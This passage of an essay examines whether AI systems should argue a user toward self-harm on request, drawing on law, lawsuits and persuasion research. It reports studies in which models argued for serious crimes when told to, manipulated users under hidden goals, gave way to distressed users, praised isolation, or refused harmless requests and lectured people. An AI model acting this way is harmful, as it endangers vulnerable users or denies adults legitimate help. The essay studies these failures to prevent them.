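The Bill would have required much more than a request. Nugent (2026) explains in *UK End of Life Bill*, a supporter's summary, that it covered adults with capacity who were expected to die within six months. They would have needed a "clear, settled and informed wish" to end their lives, reached without coercion or pressure. Two doctors would have assessed them at least seven days apart, and a panel would have reviewed the case. The patient would then normally have had 14 days to reflect.

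Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, works in a similar way. Two doctors must agree that the patient is terminally ill, is able to make the decision and is acting voluntarily. The patient must make the request both orally and in writing, in front of witnesses. The doctor must explain the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control, and must refer the patient for counselling if a mental disorder may be impairing their judgment. Patients can change their minds at any time, and the doctor must offer them a chance to do so. Anyone who coerces a patient into making the request, or uses undue influence to obtain it, commits a felony.

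Under either set of rules, asking to be talked into dying would count against the patient. Someone who told an Oregon doctor "I haven't decided, so please convince me" would show that they did not yet have the wish the doctor was supposed to confirm. The doctor could explain the options and answer questions, but could not treat that request as permission to argue for death.

Distinguishing between carrying out a wish and producing one also answers the defender's question about mere words. A doctor's help is more direct than any argument, but it comes after the patient has made a decision and other people have checked it. Persuasion changes the decision itself, so it can undermine the voluntary choice that makes the doctor's help lawful.

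Assisted dying laws do not ban every attempt to influence a patient. A woman who tells her dying husband that she would understand if he asked for help to end his life is giving an honest opinion. Undue influence usually means something stronger, such as exploiting his dependence on her. But Oregon's law does not give anyone a right to persuade a patient to make that request.

Swiss law comes closer to what the defender needs. Article 115 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes inciting or assisting a suicide only if the motive is selfish. A person who talked a capable adult into suicide out of compassion might therefore commit no crime under that article, but this would depend on the speaker's motive, not on whether the adult had asked. A company that argued for suicide to keep a paying customer would have difficulty claiming an unselfish motive.

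### Lawsuits against AI companies

Most of the legal action over chatbots and self-harm has been civil, because criminal intent is hard to attribute to an AI company. People who sue for negligence or a defective product do not have to prove that the company meant harm. In June 2026, a mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, alleging that the chatbot's design led to the suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

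Some plaintiffs are users who survived. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide because OpenAI had not built in adequate safeguards. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these claims are allegations rather than court findings.

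OpenAI cited a user's own conduct in its defence in an earlier case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product. It said he had bypassed its safeguards and broken terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

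American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death. They made exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or had caused the state of mind that led to it. Many states also reduce a plaintiff's damages in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the fault.

If a user had asked for persuasion, the company could also argue that the system only did what the user wanted. The plaintiff could reasonably reply that a developer that knows some users will make this request cannot easily call it unforeseeable, and may have been careless in failing to prepare for it. A company whose terms forbid such requests would also struggle to argue that it had relied on the user's consent.

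Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. An AI company therefore can't assume it has the protection that Melchert-Dinkel received in Minnesota. The two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no trial court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

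Adam Raine and Garcia's son were both minors, and neither the Florida ruling nor the settlements established how far an adult's request to be persuaded would count as a defence.

### How far the law is a guide to the moral question

An act can be legal and still be wrong. Encouraging someone toward an injury too minor to count as grievous bodily harm falls outside section 184, but it may still be cruel. Likewise, free speech law stops the government from punishing some speech that is clearly wrong.

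An act can also be illegal without being wrong in every case. A man who helps his dying wife end her life after years of trying to dissuade her breaks English law, but many people would not blame him, and prosecutors may not charge him. Legislators write rules without examining each case, so they may refuse to make an exception for the few people who deserve it because too many others would abuse it.

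This makes the law a better guide for an AI developer than for a friend. A developer, like a legislator, sets rules for people it does not know, so the practical reasons for not accepting a request as a defence also apply to the developer.

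## How AI systems persuade, and what their developers tell them to do

A developer that sets rules for people it does not know also has to consider how persuasive its system is, because a more persuasive system would injure more people if it granted requests for persuasion toward self-harm. On the subjects researchers have been able to test, current AI systems persuade better than highly skilled humans.

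### Measured against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI system.

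In the first two experiments, AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, moved it by 8.3 points. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points. The debaters did not improve significantly even after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at each point in their own conversations.

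Speed and volume explain much of the difference. The AI systems sent almost 300 words at a time in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims also changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

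The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, more than anyone can check in a quarter of an hour. A system could therefore use only apparent reasons and still leave the person without a fair chance to weigh them, which matters for distinguishing rational persuasion from manipulation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

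### Open and covert persuasion

AI seems to persuade people far less when they have not entered a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

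Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. These arguments are reassuring about elections, but a person who asks an AI system to talk them into self-harm has chosen an openly persuasive conversation, so the larger figure is more relevant to their case. The comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers assigned participants to the conversation and none of them had asked for it.

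Someone who asks to be persuaded knows it is coming, and a defender of the request might say that this protects them. The evidence is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, whereas taking away the AI's facts did. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 British policy issues. The subjects and the form of the warning differed, which may explain the conflict. A user who has asked for persuasion may be somewhat more guarded than one who hasn't, but the defender can't assume that the user is safe.

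### Why the results may not carry over to self-harm

Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which an AI system tries to talk people into self-harm, so any estimate of how persuasive it would be has to come from research on other topics.

There are several reasons to expect a weaker effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, and people often know little about a policy but a great deal about their own lives. Giving away part of a £1 bonus also costs almost nothing. Earlier work the same researchers cite found that fact-heavy conversations, which are good at changing opinions, are less effective at prompting political action.

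Other differences suggest the opposite. The participants were paid survey volunteers, whereas a person in crisis may have the tunnel vision that Teismann and colleagues describe. An ambivalent person is already partly inclined toward what the system would argue for. Participants also talked to strangers, while some users have confided in the same chatbot for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

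Persuasion toward self-harm is dangerous even though its effects fade. Coppersmith and colleagues found that suicidal intent can rise and fall within hours, so persuasion that lasted a single evening could be enough. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI systems they had allowed to lie substantially increased people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the increase. A correction would come too late for someone who had already died.

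The effect of persuasion may also depend on its direction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views but never more confident, even when the AI supported those views. If the same were true of someone in crisis, a system that argued for self-harm could weaken the person's wish to live even if it didn't strengthen their wish to die. The 21-point figure is therefore not an estimate of how many users a system could talk into self-harm, though it is a reason not to assume that the number would be negligible.

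### Whether systems will argue for harm when told to

A persuasive system does no such damage if it declines to argue for harm. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, separately from whether it succeeds. The researchers instructed each tested model to persuade a user of a given statement. GPT-4o played the user, who began by disagreeing, and automated judges classified each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal or neither. The main judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time on a sample of replies that left out obvious refusals.

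The 600 statements ranged from harmless opinions to calls for serious crimes. Every model argued for the harmless opinions. For the 100 statements that urged serious crimes, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 30% of the time, while others, such as o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost always refused. GPT-4o attempted it for 59 of the 100, but refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same crimes.

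That gap matters for self-harm because a developer that has trained its system to withhold information about methods has not necessarily trained it to refuse to argue for the act. The evaluation did not test persuasion toward self-harm. Its harmful statements concerned physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture, all of which injure other people, and its simulated user had not asked to be persuaded. A system may detect the danger more easily when the person asking is also the person at risk, but if it was trained to please its users, it may also be less likely to refuse.

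Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a rerun from February, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the serious crimes. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. Earlier versions of Gemini had also varied widely from release to release. These models are also out of date, so the results are a poor guide to which current system is safest. They show that a developer can bring such compliance close to zero and that a later release can undo the improvement.

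A model that persuades well won't necessarily argue for harmful things. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on political issues with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that almost never argued for serious crimes.

If a system agrees to persuade a user who types "convince me", it may not limit itself to the arguments the user expects. *CogManip* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 hidden goals, such as steering the user toward a particular option. The model tended to use emotional control strategies that weakened users' autonomy and resistance.

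### Giving way to people in distress

Distress can also make a system more accommodating. *Adaptive Capitulation*, published in July 2026, tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 with three scripted conversations. In each one, a user described feeling desperate, then said people treated them as past their prime at thirty, and finally asked for something they hoped would win respect. The user asked for a luxury item in the first script, ways to meet a famous partner in the second, and help losing weight, possibly with medication and cosmetic surgery, in the third. Each model answered each script 100 times, for a total of 900 sessions.

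*Adaptive Capitulation* coded separately whether the reply told the user that what they wanted would not solve the underlying problem, and whether the reply still endorsed it or helped the user get it.

| Model | Said it would not solve the problem | Endorsed it or helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

All three models nearly always gave the reassuring message, so someone who checked only for that would have rated them about equally. But GPT and Grok usually went on to help with what they had just played down.

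The percentages are less reliable than 900 sessions might suggest. The models ran at a setting that minimizes random variation, so the 100 answers to each script were probably nearly identical. In effect, the study observed each model in three situations. An adult who feels low still has the right to buy a handbag, and none of the scripts mentioned a wish for self-harm.

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) examines a case closer to requested persuasion. The researchers varied the level of supportiveness required by the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. One user asked for encouragement to keep going longer without speaking to anyone, and several responses praised the isolation as strength or independence. Claude and MiniMax consistently declined to endorse harmful goals of this kind, named the risks and suggested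 alternatives. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became less safe under a highly supportive prompt. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards by asking for more warmth.

### What the written rules say about self-harm

Developers' written rules address self-harm more directly than these tests do. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) reproduces part of the one for Claude Opus 4.7. That prompt instructs Claude not to encourage or facilitate self-harm, and not to create content that would support self-destructive behavior "even if the person requests this". The prompt does not apply when other companies use the model through Anthropic's programming interface. In that case, the model's behavior depends on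 its training and any instructions those companies write.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm. Google's guidelines for Gemini, as Kowal and colleagues quote them, prohibit content that "encourages or enables dangerous activities".

These rules limit what the system itself may do. They apply however voluntary the user's choice is, so they are not soft paternalism. Refusing to argue for self-harm does not override anyone's choice, although a critic might call the rules hard paternalism because they apply even to voluntary choices.

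OpenAI's terms of use, by contrast, set rules for the user. They forbid people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, as the company pointed out in its defence to the Raine lawsuit. Applying this rule even to capable adults looks more like hard paternalism. The paternalism is mild, since the rule governs only the use of one company's product, and OpenAI may also have reasons for it unrelated to the user's good, such as avoiding liability.

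### Risks taken alone, manipulation and waivers

The rules differ more over dangers that fall short of self-harm. A soft paternalist could accept Anthropic's guidance on the climber, which lets Claude express concern but leaves the decision to the climber. Google's phrase about dangerous activities, read literally, makes no exception for risks that people take alone, so it could stop Gemini from encouraging the climb. Even then, it would limit only what Gemini says, and the climber could still go.

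Kowal and colleagues quote a passage from a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which states that the assistant's intention is "never to persuade the user". The passage also mentions getting the user and the assistant "back on the same page", so it is more plausibly about the assistant's own aims when the two disagree than about all persuasion. Taken literally, it would prevent ChatGPT from encouraging a smoker to quit even if the smoker asked. Anthropic's rule is narrower because it forbids manipulation, not persuasion in general, but its definition of manipulation makes no exception for a smoker who asks for exaggeration. Both rules restrict only the system's conduct, not the user's.

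*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) offers a principle that would more readily allow a system to persuade the smoker. Its authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a research paper, not company policy. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The smoker has a higher-order goal. A person who is undecided about self-harm has no settled goal for the system to serve, so their request would not count as consented guidance.

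Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This resembles soft paternalism because Claude follows the user's wishes until it has reason for doubt, although that reason is danger rather than evidence that the choice is involuntary. A request for persuasion toward self-harm would itself be a sign of risk, so the user could not waive these suggestions when making one.

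Another rule in the Claude prompt is harder to classify. In ambiguous cases, Claude should try to ensure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. This is at most soft paternalism if Claude asks a question and accepts the answer, but it is closer to hard paternalism if Claude keeps steering a calm, informed adult toward its own idea of health.

Written rules also don't guarantee that an AI system will follow them. Kowal and colleagues point out that the persuasion attempts they recorded contradicted the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

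### Too protective of adults

Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system meant to help people flourish can push them toward a limited set of values and justify the pressure as benevolent. *Adaptive Capitulation* contains a possible example. Claude gave the user who asked about luxury goods no shopping information and asked an average of four questions per reply, sometimes as many as seven. The study also counts this kind of restriction as a failure, because it reduces the user's autonomy and trust.

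Criticism of how AI systems handle self-harm is mostly about how they refuse. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that models often turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and that people who mention self-harm are typically expressing distress, not asking for harmful help. It distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with the person, both of which happen when a system ends the conversation because someone mentions suicide.

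The tone of a refusal also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusals across different kinds of harm and found those about suicide and self-harm the most caring. Yet about 40% of these still expressed a negative stance, which is a poor way to address people who may already feel ashamed. Mental health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) thought refusals could be especially harmful to users in distress, and users often read a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong.

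This evidence supports answering ordinary questions, talking about suicide and declining requests without blaming the user, but it doesn't support arguing for self-harm on request. A user who felt judged by a refusal was objecting to the judgment, which the system could have avoided while still refusing to persuade.

### Too deferential

The opposite complaint is that systems comply with requests they should refuse. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, GPT and Grok did so for nearly every distressed user, and several models encouraged a user's isolation when asked to. Plaintiffs suing AI companies make similar allegations about self-harm, which courts have yet to decide. But none of these tests included an adult asking to be talked into self-harm, so they don't show how often current systems would agree.

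Both complaints can be true of the same system, which could withhold shopping advice from one adult and encourage another to give up all human contact. Results in *SIGMA* suggest that developers can correct one fault without worsening the other. Researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University trained a model on a specification they had adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution. In one version, its score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while the share of harmless requests it refused went from 1.2% to 0.8%. The harmful tasks involved software tools, not conversations with people in crisis. But a rule against arguing for self-harm is much narrower than a general ban on harmful tasks, so it should be easier to enforce without refusing adults the information and discussion they want.

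## What a respectful answer contains

Declining to argue for self-harm is only a small part of an AI system's reply. The system also has to decide whether to stay in the conversation, what to ask, what to discuss, and when to bring in other people. A friend who says "I'm not going to talk you into that" can then sit down and ask what happened, or walk out.

### Why a telephone number is not enough

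The reply should include a crisis line, because calling one reduces the immediate danger. But many people don't call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 American adults who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis. Over half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. About a third had turned to AI because they feared judgment from other people. The respondents were volunteers, most were satisfied with the AI system they had used, and only four had been actively suicidal at the time, so the figures may not hold for everyone in crisis. Still, a reply that contains only a helpline's number does little for someone who avoids helplines.

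In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The scripted user began each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, then declined every suggestion of outside help (up to ten times) and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

All the chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of only 0.01. The table shows how often four of the chatbots did each thing, as a percentage of their replies to refusals.

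| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini repeated the referral and almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude always asked, but it hardly ever mentioned anyone else who could help. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the referral and asked about safety, but like the others it rarely asked why the user didn't want to call. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked that question.

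Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. That could deepen the isolation of someone who already confides only in a chatbot. Real conversations may go differently, because the scripted user had no history and never explained a refusal, and the researchers tested the models without the instructions that companies add in their apps. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

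*Beyond the Single Turn* helps explain why a referral alone can fail. In the study, 32 users and 21 mental health professionals rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals, both near the middle of the scale. In interviews, however, one professional said that giving only a crisis number could feel like the AI "hanging up on them". One user felt infantilized when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew that doctors existed. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later thought it was right.

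*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) goes further and argues that abrupt refusals can cause psychological harm, which may raise the risk of physical harm. This is plausible for someone in severe distress, but the evidence comes from users' descriptions, and nobody has measured how often such harm occurs.

Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system rather than to them. One liked a companion app's message that it was still learning to talk about a topic. That wording would be dishonest in response to a request for persuasion toward self-harm, because a capable system could write the argument and is choosing not to. The system can say that it is choosing not to, and that the person did nothing wrong by asking.

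### Asking about suicide

A user who asks to be persuaded toward suicide already has the idea, so asking them about it will not introduce it. Even for people who have not raised the subject, research gives little support to the common worry that asking about suicide will put the idea into their heads.

Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies in which people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. Suicidal thoughts fell very slightly afterwards, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies comparing people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. The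 pooled results showed no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, non-suicidal injury or distress, but the researchers want more good trials before harm is ruled out.

Frequent questioning may affect some people differently. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some people at high risk said that repeated phone surveys had intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and no one reported it had influenced their behaviour. Contact with a person seems easier to bear. About 68% of participants in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* believed a check-in with a researcher had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little.

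Researchers, not chatbots, asked the questions in all of these studies. But the evidence is good enough to justify asking a user directly once, and again if something changes. It gives weaker support for asking as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, which asked about the user's safety in 91% of its replies after the user had changed the subject.

A professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* described how clinicians judge urgency. They ask whether the person has a plan, intends to act, is able to act, and has made an attempt before, and each yes makes them more concerned. A user who wants to be persuaded is still hesitating, so the system can also ask what the hesitation is about.

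### Planning for the next few hours

If the person is not in immediate danger, the system can help them make a safety plan, a short list in their own words of what to do when suicidal feelings return. According to *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, such a plan typically has six parts:

- the signs that a crisis is coming;
- things the person can do alone to cope;
- people who can take their mind off it;
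- friends or relatives they can ask for help;
- professional services;
- ways to make their surroundings safer.

The best recent evidence on safety planning comes from two American jails. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people at risk of suicide to enhanced standard care, either alone or with a planning session and follow-up calls from the same clinician. They analysed the 655 who were released. Over the next year, the planning group had 42% fewer "suicide events" (1.82 per person per year, against 3.11), a measure that combines attempts, deaths, preparations and hospital stays. The group had 55% fewer attempts.

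Going by the unadjusted counts, planning seems to have mostly reduced repeated suicide events. About the same share of each group had no suicide event (45.3% with planning and 46.6% without), but 3.5% of the planning group had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the group without it.

Earlier research had similar results. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, a meta-analysis of six studies with 3,536 participants, found that the risk of suicidal behaviour was 43% lower with a plan. About 16 people had to receive a plan for one to benefit. House (2022), an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Leeds, replied under the same title that some of the studies had not defined suicidal behaviour clearly and that "we cannot conclude much". The jail trial used standard definitions, which partly answers this objection. Planning may not help everyone, though. *Safety Planning Interventions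 for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* found no benefit from planning alone in five studies of young people.

Neither the meta-analysis nor the jail trial found a significant effect on suicidal thoughts. Planning seems to change behavior more than feelings, which suits someone whose readiness to act may pass within hours even if the wish to die remains.

Staying in touch may also help. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent short letters to patients who had left treatment, saying little more than that he hoped they were well. Those who received the letters had a lower suicide rate than those who didn't. National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* describes a 2026 review by Homan, Marciniak and colleagues of 36 randomized trials of brief therapy and contact after a suicide attempt. The interventions reduced further attempts, but reduced suicidal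 thoughts only in the short term. The evidence was strongest for brief therapy, so a friendly message may not be enough.

Trained people delivered most of this help, and nobody has shown that a plan made with a chatbot works as well. But a plan takes little effort to try, and half of its parts direct the person toward other people.

### When to discuss the ethics of suicide

Some adults want to know whether suicide can ever be rational or right. An AI system should explain the main positions fairly, including those that defend a right to die, because refusing to discuss the question would withhold part of moral philosophy.

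Discussing a wish to die is different from encouraging it. In its December 2025 *Position Statement on Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia*, the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) said that people who work in suicide prevention should never hold that some people are "better off dead" and encourage them to seek death as a solution. It also said they should give help of the same quality to everyone who expresses a wish to die, whatever that person's circumstances. IASP was addressing human helpers, but a system that talks with suicidal users does some of the same work.

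A helper can follow IASP's rule and still believe that some people have good reasons to die. The rule requires the helper not to pick those people out and urge them on, and the evidence on how badly people judge each other's lives supports that. A critic might object that this assumes nobody has good reasons to die, but the rule doesn't depend on that assumption.

The rule also covers people who are terminally ill. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026) points out that law and good practice in England and Wales make no exception for them in suicide prevention, and that the first response to a wish to hasten death is the same as for other suicidal thoughts. If a dying user asks about assisted dying where it is legal, the system can explain the law and the available care, and ask how they are. It should not recommend an assisted death.

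The answer should change when the discussion stops being about suicide in general. The clearest sign is that the user applies the arguments to their own life. Other signs include earlier messages about hopelessness, a deadline, a farewell, or a request to leave out the objections. A single sign may mean little. Someone who survived an attempt twenty years ago may have good reason to read philosophers on suicide, and a novelist may need a deadline for the plot. A user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted chatbots to ask what people mean before refusing. When the signs are unclear, the system could ask whether the user has been thinking about suicide for personal reasons.

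A person who says yes still has the right to talk about ideas, but the system should put the debate aside and find out whether they are safe. It can return to the philosophy later, when the person is not looking to the discussion for a decision.

### A duty to act in the user's interest

A system that changes course in this way is acting on a view of what is good for the user. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that systems should be required to do so. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in another's interest, because clients depend on expertise they cannot check and are therefore easy to exploit. Erickson thinks conversational AI systems should meet a similar standard because companies design them to seem attentive and competent, and people confide in them as they would in an adviser. The companies could bear the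 legal duty.

Under this proposal, the system would disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and put the user's interests ahead of keeping them engaged. It would also refuse requests for self-harm advice, much as a doctor would.

One objection is that a system required to serve my interests threatens my autonomy. It might refuse to help me choose a vape, and I may not share its view of my interests. Erickson replies that a fiduciary can refuse extreme requests while still giving people information about risky things. He suggests drawing the line by considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls only on the user, but he admits that this leaves hard cases.

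Consent matters in fiduciary law, as a defender of requested persuasion could point out, because the law forbids advisers to profit at a client's expense without it. But the client consents only to the adviser's conflict of interest. A patient may agree to see a doctor who owns shares in a drug company, but the doctor must still not prescribe a drug that will injure them.

The autonomy objection is strongest when a client has made a decision the adviser dislikes. If a client wants to reject a generous settlement, a good lawyer warns them and then follows their instructions. The undecided user has given no such instruction, so a fiduciary can decline to push them toward self-harm without overruling them. The proposal also gives developers a reason to do more than decline, because an adviser who only avoided blame would not be serving the client.

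### Alerting other people

Erickson would let a system share private information without the user's explicit permission only in extraordinary circumstances. His example is a criminal investigation, which leaves open whether a threat of suicide would also qualify.

An alert can do serious harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* explains that crisis services in the United States may trace a caller's location and send police when they detect imminent risk. Some encounters between police and people in mental distress have ended badly. One user said that this risk made crisis lines much less useful to her. A clinician described clients who felt betrayed after she called for help and who said they would tell her nothing next time. She could try to repair the relationship, but she doubted that an AI system could.

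A false alarm also exposes someone's most private thoughts with no benefit, and a very large provider would raise many of them. An alert to a relative could reach the person the user is afraid of.

It is better to help the user contact someone before alerting anyone without permission. The system can ask whom the user trusts and help write the message. The professionals also suggested offering a choice, such as calling or texting, because choosing reminds people they have some control. An alert without permission is defensible only if the person seems about to act, will not contact anyone, and is likely to get real help as a result. Developers should tell users about any such policy before they confide in the system, as therapists tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality. Some users will then hide more, which is a real drawback, but a secret policy would betray those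 who trusted the system.

### Three replies

The smoker has decided to quit and wants the system to manipulate them into doing it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that users should be able to choose whether an AI system acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The smoker wants a coach, so the system can agree to nag, ask when the cravings come and why earlier attempts failed, and settle on a word the smoker can use to make it stop.

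A respectful answer should turn down the request to exaggerate. The true risks of smoking are bad enough, and a smoker who catches one exaggeration may doubt everything else. The answer can remind the smoker of a promise to a daughter, if they want that, but it shouldn't call them weak after a lapse. It can also suggest a doctor or a stop-smoking service as extra help, which the smoker is free to ignore.

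The climber has not decided, so the system serves them better as a collaborator. It asks about their experience, what draws them to this route and who would go with them. It can then say sincerely what is wonderful about the climb and, if the climber wants a rousing speech, write one and include the accident record with it. It might suggest talking to someone who has done the route. The decision stays with the climber, and the system doesn't need to reopen it in every message.

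A crisis line would be out of place in that reply. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found 274 cases in which models put crisis resources into therapy exercises where they were clinically inappropriate, which can undermine a patient's trust. But if the climber says they don't much care whether they come back, the danger is no longer just a risk they accept for the sake of something they value. The system should stop encouraging the climb and ask what they mean.

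A reply to someone who asks to be talked into self-harm should begin with a short, plain refusal and an offer to keep talking. It might read: "I won't try to talk you into hurting yourself. You haven't done anything wrong by asking, and I'd like to keep talking. Are you thinking about suicide right now?" The refusal comes first so the person doesn't wonder whether the system might agree later. It is short because a lecture would make the conversation about the system's rules. The question is direct because what should come next depends on the answer.

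If the person may act soon, the system should urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line now, find someone they trust to be with, and move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves. It should keep each message brief, since people in a crisis may not take in much.

If there is no immediate danger, the system can slow down and ask what has happened. It can listen to why the person wants to die without agreeing that they should or adding reasons of its own. It can ask about the part of them that isn't sure. It should not promise that everything will get better, because that isn't certain. It can truthfully say that the most intense periods often ease within hours, and help the person plan how to get through tonight.

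The system should mention a crisis line in this conversation too. If the user says no, it can ask why. Someone who is afraid of the police needs a different suggestion from someone who once waited an hour for a crisis line to answer, and either might be willing to text a sister. The system should explain that it is suggesting another person because it cannot see the user, visit them or be sure it has judged the danger correctly. It can keep talking while they decide, and raise the suggestion again later rather than after every message.

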